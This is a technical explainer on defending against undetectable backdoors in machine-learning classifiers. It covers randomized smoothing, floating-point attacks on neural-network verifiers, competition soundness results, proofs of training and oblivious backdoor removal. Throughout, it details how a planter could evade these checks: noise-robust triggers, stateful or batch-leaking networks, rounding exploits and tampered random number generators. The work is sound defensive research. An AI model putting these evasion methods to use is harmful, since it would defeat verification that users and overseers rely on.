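Suppose f refuses a share p of the first cloud. The worst possible f places its approvals where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, those places are everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the edit. For an edit of length r, this worst f refuses the following share of the second cloud:

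Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

That share is above one half exactly when r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p refuses at least as much of the second cloud, regardless of who built it or why. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because any longer edit changes the smoothed label of some f with the same p.

To change the smoothed label of a photograph whose noisy copies all had the same label, a trigger must work on at least half of the noisy copies of the edited version. Because of the same overlap, a trigger that does this with an edit of length 0.09 and σ = 0.25 would also work on at least 36% of the noisy copies of the original. Anyone who added noise to an ordinary photograph would then see the label flip about a third of the time, so the backdoor would not be black-box undetectable.

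Randomized smoothing disables the signature backdoor without detecting it. Noise with σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, scrambles the lowest bits of every colour value, so almost no noisy copy of an input has a valid signature. The smoothed honest and backdoored classifiers therefore give the same label, except with negligible probability.

This is how smoothing avoids the obstacle to certification by queries alone. The bank still certifies honest and backdoored classifiers equally often, but the certificates describe the smoothed classifier g and are equally reliable in both cases. If the bank ran the delivered classifier directly on a customer's photograph, the certificates would not protect it.

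### A version for scores

Goldwasser and colleagues included a smoothing theorem in the same paper as their backdoors. It applies to a model h that outputs a score between −1 and +1. The smoothed score h̃(x) is the average of h over noisy copies of x. Theorem 7.1 gives one bound on its robustness and one on its accuracy:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − y‖

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

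The robustness bound requires only that h's scores stay within the range. The printed proof omits a cross term in one step, but the bound is still true. A direct calculation improves the constant from e√2 ≈ 3.84 to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

The accuracy bound assumes that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance and that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region. The proof also sets the correct score to zero outside that region, so the score must approach zero near the edge.

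These assumptions are unrealistic for photographs. At σ = 0.25, the bound keeps the added error below 0.1 only if the correct score differs by no more than 0.2 between any two images, including an all-black and an all-white one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the bank can instead measure the accuracy of h̃ on test data. This is safe because the robustness bound doesn't depend on the accuracy assumptions.

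"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes Cohen and colleagues' method as making a strong assumption, that the original classifier labels most points near the input correctly. Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about f". The two descriptions are compatible because the formula is valid for every f but gives a positive radius only at inputs where most noisy copies get the same label. The bank checks this by sampling.

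Theorem 7.1 covers every input because it applies to scores, which can change gradually, whereas a label has to switch somewhere. Once the bank turns scores into decisions, applicants near the threshold are again unprotected. The theorem's guarantee for decisions is also much weaker than the one from Cohen and colleagues' formula. If 99% of noisy copies score −1 and the rest +1, the average is −0.98, and Theorem 7.1 guarantees a refusal only for edits shorter than 0.064, compared with 0.58 under their formula.

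### What a planter can do about the noise

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a planter who knows σ can prepare for the noise by making larger edits or by storing the signature in an error-correcting code that survives it. The bank can add more noise, but in the extreme case the amount needed would make the classifier useless even on ordinary inputs.

The distributions of noisy copies of the original and edited photographs overlap, which limits how small a noise-resistant edit can be. Suppose the trigger must work on half of the noisy copies of the edited photograph, but must work on fewer than one in 2¹²⁸ noisy copies of the original so that nobody sets it off by accident. The edit then needs an l2 length of at least 13σ. At σ = 0.25 that is about 3.3, more than 35 times the length of the ordinary signature edit.

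An edit of this length can still be hard to see in a large photograph. Spread over all 150,528 colour values, it changes each by about two grey levels, well within the common l-infinity test radius of 8/255. At σ = 1, the minimum rises to between eight and nine levels. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 doesn't rule out such a backdoor, though this calculation doesn't show that a planter can build one.

An edit that changes every colour value in the photograph by 8/255 has an l2 length of about 12. Smoothing certificates don't cover edits this long. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be above 3 to cover the edit.

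Snoogle could also make the smoothed labels stable but wrong. A network can learn to tell heavily noised photographs from ordinary ones, so Snoogle could deliver a classifier that is accurate on clean photographs and gives noisy ones any label Snoogle chooses. If it gives the same wrong label to nearly all noisy copies of a photograph, the bank gets a valid certificate with a large radius for that wrong label. The bank should therefore measure the accuracy of g, because the accuracy of f reveals little about it.

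A customer who can't change a certified label may still be able to block a decision. Cohen and colleagues note that an edit slightly shorter than the true robust radius can split the noisy copies almost evenly, which makes the procedure abstain.

### Accuracy with noise

Noise destroys some of the information a classifier needs. An ordinary network also isn't trained on noisy images, so its labels vary a lot between noisy copies of the same image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base network was trained only on clean images. Smoothing is valid for any delivered classifier, but it may therefore certify little unless the seller trained the classifier with noise.

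If the classifier is already trained, it can help to add a denoiser, a second network that removes most of the noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as f. The bank could get the denoiser from a different supplier, and the certificate would hold even if that supplier were untrustworthy.

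Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, as the denoiser. They then trained the classifier further on images where the denoiser's estimate of the noise was badly wrong. The table compares their ImageNet results with those from 2019.

| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues: correct on unedited images | Cohen and colleagues: certified accuracy | Hedayatnia and colleagues: correct on unedited images | Hedayatnia and colleagues: certified accuracy |
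|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 79% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 79% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 68% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 68% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by about nine points. They are still far higher than the 22.4% certified accuracy of the Lipschitz network LipNeXt at radius 1. If the bank used the delivered classifier without further training, it should expect lower certified accuracy. An earlier method that combined an unmodified classifier with a diffusion model reached 62% at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.

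On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69.6% at radius 0.25 and 46.6% at radius 1. Small images tolerate less noise because shrinking a picture removes repetition between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the content recognisable when noise is added. A loan form with a few fields has almost no such repetition. Noise with σ = 0.25 would typically move an applicant's income by a quarter of its full range, so smoothing suits photographs much better than loan applications.

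### How many copies a certificate takes

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a label from 100 copies, without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds. At σ = 0.25, prediction abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more copies. For small edits, though, the increase is modest. At σ = 0.25, if every copy gets the label chosen beforehand, 16 copies are enough to certify a radius of 0.09 with a 0.1% chance of error, and 47 are enough for a one-in-a-billion chance. The chance of error never reaches zero, but a customer who resubmits an edited photograph thousands of times would gain very little from a one-in-a-billion chance.

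Smoothing becomes computationally demanding at larger radii. The next table gives the largest radius the bank can certify at σ = 0.25 with a 0.1% chance of error if all copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius (l2) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Lin and colleagues speed up smoothing about tenfold on standard hardware, and by up to 494 times on small devices. They run the network on the original input, estimate how noise would affect its output, and draw random samples from that estimate. This assumes that most of the network is roughly linear near the input. A planter can easily violate that assumption, for example by adding a component that has no effect at the input itself but changes the labels of its noisy copies. The shortcut may suit a bank that trusts its supplier, but using it on an untrusted classifier defeats the main reason for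 smoothing.

### When the delivered program breaks the theorem's assumptions

The theorem allows f to be any function, even a random one, but its output on one noisy copy must not depend on the others. A delivered program can break this condition by storing information between calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. Certificates computed during the first million calls would no longer hold after the switch.

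Memory of earlier copies is especially dangerous if Snoogle runs the classifier on its own servers. Snoogle could average 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph to recover each colour value to within about a fifth of a grey level. It could then identify the photograph the bank was testing and choose its answers accordingly. The bank should run the classifier itself and reset it between copies.

Processing many copies in one batch creates a similar risk. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that a malicious network design can let inputs in the same batch affect each other's results. They also built a tool that analyses a network's structure and can prove that this doesn't happen. When they ran it on publicly shared models, they found more than 200 that unintentionally leaked information between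 inputs.

Computer arithmetic can also invalidate the certificate. A computer rounds each number after adding noise, and the rounded result can retain traces of the original number. A malicious classifier can use these traces to recognise which image the bank is testing. As a result, the two clouds barely overlap in practice, although they would overlap in exact arithmetic.

Voráček and Hein constructed such a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Standard smoothing certified all 1,000 test images at an l2 radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Voráček and Hein suggest that a dishonest company could use the trick to fake certificates on a test set it had already seen.

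Their remedy is to round each noisy copy to whole grey levels before the classifier sees it, and to draw the rounded noise directly from random integers. This restores the guarantee with almost no loss of speed or accuracy. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% instead of 60.2%. The bank's own software must do the rounding, because rounding inside Snoogle's program would come too late.

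### Who supplies the random numbers

Smoothing also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues made small changes to a standard random number generator and measured the effect on certificates for 500 CIFAR-10 images. The largest overstatement of any image's certified radius was by a factor of 81. That version of the attack more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images that kept their label, and overstated it by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for another 10%. Such errors matter because Cohen and colleagues' attacks on an ImageNet classifier succeeded 53% of the time when edits could be twice as long as the certified radius.

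The strongest attack should also be the easiest to notice. Its noise is never negative, and in a separate test with such noise, the number of correctly labelled images fell from 374 to 314. A subtler version more than doubled the radius for only 4% of images, but its output passed a standard test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 samples.

The NIST randomness tests can detect these attacks if given enough data. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for three of the tests, but those three detected the subtler attacks reliably only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits. Running the full set takes hours, which is too long to repeat while a system is in use. Dahiya and colleagues recommend checking the Gaussian noise itself with several tests on about 100,000 samples, because no single test detected every attack. They add that passing tests is not enough, and that outside experts should be able to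 examine the generator's design and code.

Even perfectly Gaussian noise is unsafe if Snoogle knows it in advance, because Snoogle could build a classifier that behaves well on just those noisy copies. Voráček and Hein suggest saving work by drawing one set of noise and reusing it for every image. The bank can still do this, but it should draw the set after Snoogle delivers the classifier and keep it secret from Snoogle's customers, who could otherwise design their edits around it.

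## How a certificate can be wrong in practice

Rounding can invalidate both a smoothing certificate and a proof from the weights. A verifier usually proves a theorem about a network that computes with real numbers, but the bank runs a program that uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. That program can have an adversarial example even if the theorem is correct. Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, some of which have led to false certificates.

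### A sum that depends on its order

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 exactly, but not 16,777,217. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. The 64-bit format gives 1 both times, but has the same problem with larger numbers.

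A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds or thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. When a chip computes the sum in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program could produce.

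### Early attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradicted certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and for each they chose 32 images that MIPVerify had certified. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched for an adversarial example within the certified radius. They repeated the search for five ways of computing the network in PyTorch.

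The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 involved Winograd convolution, a faster way to compute convolutions that produces larger rounding errors. Many of the other searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time, so 82 is a minimum.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify such borderline cases, which happened to protect it from rounding errors. They no longer protected it once Jia and Rinard could also choose the network. They built one that CROWN certified at an input, and found adversarial examples for it in all five implementations.

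Zombori and colleagues (2021) also built networks to make a verifier give wrong results, but exploited rounding errors in the verifier's calculations. MIPVerify, for example, turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver, which also uses floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues later tried this attack on a range of verifiers. The attack worked on MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, but not on those that only carry bounds from layer to layer.

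### Certificates for a program the bank doesn't run

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Some of the verifiers, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, allowed for rounding in their own calculations. The test networks were altered versions of a digit classifier, and their accuracy was 98.11% in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. The drop depended on the number format in two of the networks and on the order of addition in three, not on the input.

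Szász and colleagues ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes. They then gave each verifier 100 test images and counted it as fooled if it certified any of them.

| What changes the network's behaviour | Environments where accuracy fell to 0.11% | Verifier configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
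| Number format | The targeted format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one library on a graphics card, processing ten images at a time instead of one raised the accuracy of the easiest network from 0.11% to 98.11%.

The first row is the most worrying for the bank. If the bank verified one of these networks with 64-bit numbers and ran it with 32-bit numbers, it could hold certificates for a classifier that gets almost every image wrong. The last row is weaker evidence, because none of the eight environments triggered the hidden behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch it, since it is very hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

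A bank would quickly notice an accuracy of 0.11% if it tested the classifier on the machine that makes its decisions. But Szász and colleagues point out that the environment can trigger any change in behaviour. A planter could have the environment switch on a signature check, which would leave accuracy normal.

The problem extends beyond these eight verifiers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed program if the verifier uses the program's order of addition, number format and rounding rule. If the program may add in any order, a verifier that uses only one order can produce bounds that miss a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not fix this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

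### Planting adversarial examples to test verifiers

Bugs in verifiers are difficult to notice because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a set involving small vision transformers, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver.

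In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers by training networks to have hidden adversarial examples. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each input one of two labels at random. For ten of these inputs, they also chose a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to give the wrong label there.

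The training loss had two conflicting parts. One pushed the network towards the wrong label at each chosen point, but stopped once that label led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. The other was adversarial training, which corrects the network wherever an attack succeeds. When each round used only the newest attack on each input, no planted example stayed hidden. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

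They then attacked every trained network with AutoAttack and with a gradient attack that used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded a planted example if either attack found any adversarial example for its input. This left 206 hidden examples in 25 of the 26 networks. In two networks, they measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly labelled point. The average was less than 0.001 in both, although the radii were 0.2 and 0.5. Because ten inputs have no planted example, developers cannot assume that every problem has one.

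Any certificate for an input with a planted example is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou:

| Verifier | Networks with false certificates | False certificates on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | 7 or 10 of 10, depending on settings |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | 4 or 10 of 10, depending on settings |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers and one with tanh units | 29 of 30 |
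| Marabou, 2024 version | None | 0 |
| PyRAT | None | 0 |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the transformers, so they faced fewer problems.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches sit exactly side by side, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A bank that used both verifiers as a cross-check could have received the same false certificate twice. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with the external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

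SoundnessBench is better at finding large errors than small ones. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making their bounds too narrow. On the four networks they tried, the first false certificate appeared only when they had narrowed the bounds by 26% to 50%. A verifier can therefore pass the benchmark with errors far larger than rounding would normally cause.

### Incorrect results at VNN-COMP

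VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers found the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. They therefore scored the 2025 entries twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track.

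| Verifier | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | Not entered | 0 |
| ACT | Not entered | Not entered | 10 |
| SuperSimple | Not entered | Not entered | 14 |
| Agate | Not entered | Not entered | 955 |

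The organisers also counted missing or invalid counterexamples, so these are not all false certificates. Agate's total is so high partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimising the network's outputs, and doesn't try to prove properties in the strict sense. It can report that a property holds when the search finds no violation, and its developer describes those results as unsound.

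The 2025 SoundnessBench problems show how much the tolerance matters. With no tolerance, α,β-CROWN was credited with counterexamples to all 50 problems, yet CORA was credited with proofs of 18 and NeuralSAT with proofs of 12. A proof and a counterexample for the same problem cannot both be correct if they concern the same program. With the small tolerance, CORA's total of incorrect results rose by exactly 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12.

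In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property, any verifier that had reported a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still received full points, but no other verifier lost any. Two contradictory answers can both count as correct, so the 2026 totals may leave out some borderline false certificates. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a single environment makes the scoring repeatable but cannot settle such cases for every machine.

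α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in 3,373 problems came from the SoundnessBench set. That is a very good record for a bank whose supplier is honest.

### Why a hostile trainer makes this worse

In a network without a backdoor, rounding can make a certificate false only if the correct label's smallest lead within the radius is tiny. If those leads are spread evenly between 0 and 5 across the certified inputs, and rounding changes a lead by at most 0.00001, only about one certificate in 500,000 is at risk. A customer who controls only the input has to search for an input with such a small lead, as Jia and Rinard did.

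Snoogle also controls the weights, so it can design a network in which rounding matters at every input. Jia and Rinard note that a network can also enlarge a rounding error until it looks like an ordinary difference between scores. They mention the bank's situation, in which someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network.

This weakens the earlier argument that a sound verifier would expose an undetectable backdoor. That argument holds only if δ, the chance of a false certificate, is small for the backdoored model. Competition results and tests on honestly trained networks cannot establish this, because a planter who knows the bank's verifier and hardware may be able to design a network for which δ is close to 1. If the contract names the verifier in advance, Snoogle knows which program to target. If the bank runs a second verifier as a cross-check, it should keep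 that verifier's name secret and preferably choose one that shares no code with the first.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is a safety margin. The bank could verify at radius 0.1, for example, and rely on the certificate only up to 0.09999. This would probably prevent most accidental errors, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, because a planter can make the errors larger than the margin.

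Conservative rounding is more principled. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can't make a bound too tight. This takes little extra computation, but DeepPoly and DeepZ already rounded this way and still certified the networks whose behavior depended on the number format. The bounds also have to account for how the deployed program does its arithmetic.

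A standard result from numerical analysis covers every order of addition at once. For a sum of n terms,

rounding error ≤ about n × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. For the three-number sum above, the limit is about 6, so a verifier that used it would treat both 0 and 1 as possible totals. For a unit that adds 1,000 terms with an average size of 0.05, the limit is 0.003. These allowances build up from layer to layer, so the verifier would certify fewer honest networks. They also don't cover Winograd convolution, which does more than change the order of addition.

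Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it, and they expected exact verification to be too slow.

Quantised networks are a more practical way to get exact results. They restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of a fixed step, so the program can use whole-number arithmetic. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The bank would have to require a quantised network before training starts, and researchers have studied robust training for these networks much less than for ordinary ones.

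Proof logs help catch bugs in the verifier, because a separate checker confirms each step. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would catch the kind of solver error that Zombori and colleagues exploited. It might miss the average-pooling bug if it took its description of the layer from the same library. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing tools of this kind each work with only one verifier, so a bank couldn't use them to check most other verifiers. A correct proof about the real-number network would also still not account for rounding in the deployed program.

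Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the deployed program itself, but they do not offer a verifier that can do this. They expect such verification to be practical only under strong assumptions, ideally that the program performs the same operations in the same order every time. The bank would have to fix the hardware, software version and batch size, and repeat the verification whenever any of them changed. The program might also run more slowly, since parallel hardware is often faster when the order of operations can vary.

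Randomized smoothing already samples the deployed program's actual outputs. Rounding inside the classifier therefore does not invalidate the certificate, as long as the bank handles the noise correctly and uses the same computing environment for certification and decisions.

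## Checking the training run and removing backdoors without finding them

A bank that can't certify Snoogle's classifier has two other ways to protect itself without looking for a backdoor. It can demand proof that Snoogle trained the classifier as agreed, or it can use the delivered classifier in a way that makes the backdoor key useless. Both can work against backdoors that no efficient test would find, but removing Snoogle's advantage doesn't necessarily make the classifier robust.

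### What a proof of training establishes

Snoogle first publishes commitments to the training data and the final weights. A commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. Snoogle then produces a cryptographic proof that the agreed program, run on the committed data, outputs the committed weights. The proof covers each step of training, including computing the loss and gradients and updating the weights. The bank can check the proof in far less time than the training took, and a cheating trainer has a negligible chance of passing.

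These proofs are usually zero-knowledge, so the bank learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true. The training procedure does not stay secret, however. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the program that checks the proof essentially encodes that procedure.

A proof of training rules out the signature backdoor, because the agreed program does not output a network with a signature check. If the proof also covered the obfuscation step, it would rule out the backdoor in obfuscated networks too, because Snoogle could no longer alter the circuit between training and obfuscation.

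An ordinary proof of training does not rule out the random Fourier feature backdoor, which requires tampering only with the random numbers. The proof shows that some random numbers exist for which the program outputs these weights. Such numbers exist for the backdoored classifier too, because Gaussian sampling could in principle produce any list of weights. To rule out the backdoor, the proof would also have to show how Snoogle chose the numbers.

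### Certifying the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. In the first, the bank supplies the random numbers. It can send a 256-bit seed, which both sides expand into the full hidden layer with a public generator. The bank should wait until Snoogle has committed to the data and the program, so that Snoogle can't tailor either to the seed. For random Fourier features, the bank can then regenerate the hidden layer and compare it with the delivered one, so that layer needs no cryptographic proof.

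Snoogle could instead choose the numbers itself and prove that it sampled them correctly, for example by proving that they came from a short seed and a public generator. In a network with 1,200 hidden units, the chance that every honestly sampled weight vector has an inner product with a given key within 0.05 of a half-integer is about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits, so if the generator behaves like a random function, almost certainly no seed gives a layer with this property, even with 10¹⁰⁰ possible keys. Snoogle could still try millions of seeds and keep the classifier that happened to treat a favoured applicant best.

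The third remedy is for several parties to toss coins jointly, using a protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981. Each party commits to a random string and reveals it only after everyone has committed. The result has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the strings have a 1, so 1011 from the bank and 0110 from Snoogle give 1101. One honest party is enough to make the result random, because nobody can adapt to a string they haven't seen. A party that dislikes the result can refuse to reveal its string, so the contract needs a penalty for that. This remedy suits a classifier that regulators or customers must also trust, since a bank that supplied the hidden layer on its own could plant a backdoor.

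None of these remedies makes the classifier more robust, and random-feature classifiers are fragile even without a backdoor. A proof of training with certified randomness therefore removes the planter's advantage but does not certify robustness. Even if the agreed program is a certified training method, the bank still has to run a verifier on the result.

*Certified but Private* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to robustness guarantees instead. Its system proves bounds from a CROWN-style verifier, so a seller can offer a certificate while keeping the weights secret. The proof took 45 seconds for a digit classifier with three layers of 20 units.

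### What proofs of training cost

Proving a training run is much harder than proving a single output. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, training is long-running, often randomized and orders of magnitude more complex. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare four earlier systems:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
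|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image network | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per iteration | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per iteration | 0.13 seconds |

At Kaizen's rate, proving a run of 10,000 iterations would take about 102 days. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a faster system that takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, or under three hours for 10,000 updates. They still consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

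Fine-tuning is easier to prove, particularly with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves every step of LoRA fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. Its system also proves that the trainer selected the batches of examples as agreed, since batch selection is another source of randomness a trainer could abuse. But a proof of fine-tuning takes the original model as given, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already there.

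For large models, Liang and colleagues' own system proves the model's test loss instead of its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Because the trainer commits first, it can't swap in another model or tune the model to the test. For the bank, this amounts to an accuracy test with secret weights, which a model with an undetectable backdoor would pass.

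Liu and Sharma replace the full proof with spot checks. After each update, their system records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data, and it replays randomly chosen updates to confirm them. For a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Spot checks are much better at catching repeated cheating than a single dishonest update, which might be enough to write a backdoor into the weights. If the system replays 1% of updates, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 dishonest updates, but only a 1% chance of catching a single one.

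The fast version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. This is a strong assumption when the trainer is Snoogle, which controls those computers.

The verifier in this scheme knows the model's starting weights. In a random-feature classifier, these include the whole hidden layer, so even a perfect record of the updates would not reveal the backdoor unless the bank had supplied or certified the starting weights.

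### When the trainer also supplies the expertise

All these methods require the client and the trainer to agree on a program. A bank that hires Snoogle only for its computers can write the program itself, but a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has to accept the program Snoogle recommends. Snoogle could then recommend a program that plants a backdoor and truthfully prove that it ran that program.

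The bank could ask another expert to review the program. The expert would easily spot a crude trick, such as an inserted signature check, but would find it harder to judge a long table of "recommended starting weights", which could contain the random Fourier feature backdoor. The expert would have to insist that every such table come from a certified source of randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work.

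### Recovering an answer from random queries

One of the inventors of the 2022 backdoors, Or Zamir, compared removing a backdoor without finding it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this kind of removal, using a technique from the 1980s called random self-reducibility. A function is random self-reducible if you can work out its value at any chosen input from its values at random inputs.

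The function 7x mod 101 multiplies x by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, so its value at 20 is 39. Suppose a program computes this function correctly for most inputs, but someone has altered it to return 0 at 20. To recover the correct value, we can pick a random number, say 64, and split 20 into 64 and 57, which add up to 20 mod 101. The program returns 44 and 96 for these, and their sum is 39 mod 101. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

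Loan applications don't wrap around like remainders, so subtracting a random application from a real one could give a negative income. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query two random points on a straight line through the input. In the toy loan classifier, the true score is 4 × income + 2 × savings − 5 × debt − 1. Suppose a customer submits a cleaned application with income 0.50, savings 0.30 and debt 0.34. Its true score is −0.10, but the backdoor raises it to +1. The bank never queries this application:

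| Point | Income | Savings | Debt | Distance from the application | Score from Snoogle's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First random point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 unit | 2.00 |
| Second random point | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1.5 units | 3.05 |

The score rises by 1.05 over half a unit, or 2.10 per unit. Going back one unit from the first point gives 2.00 − 2.10 = −0.10, the correct score. The bank repeats this with new points and uses the median, so a few corrupted answers have no effect. It chooses the distance to the second point so that this point, like the first, is uniformly distributed on its own. Snoogle can't make the model wrong at many such points without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

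Randomized smoothing also queries the model at random points, but only near the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a planter can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Their method avoids this by querying points spread over the whole range of inputs.

### Cleaning one answer or the whole model

The linear method is a local mitigator, which cleans the answer for one input at a time. For every input, including one an attacker chose, the cleaned score is within δ of a fixed ideal function, here the true linear one, except with negligible probability. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the bank needs labelled data only to check the model's accuracy.

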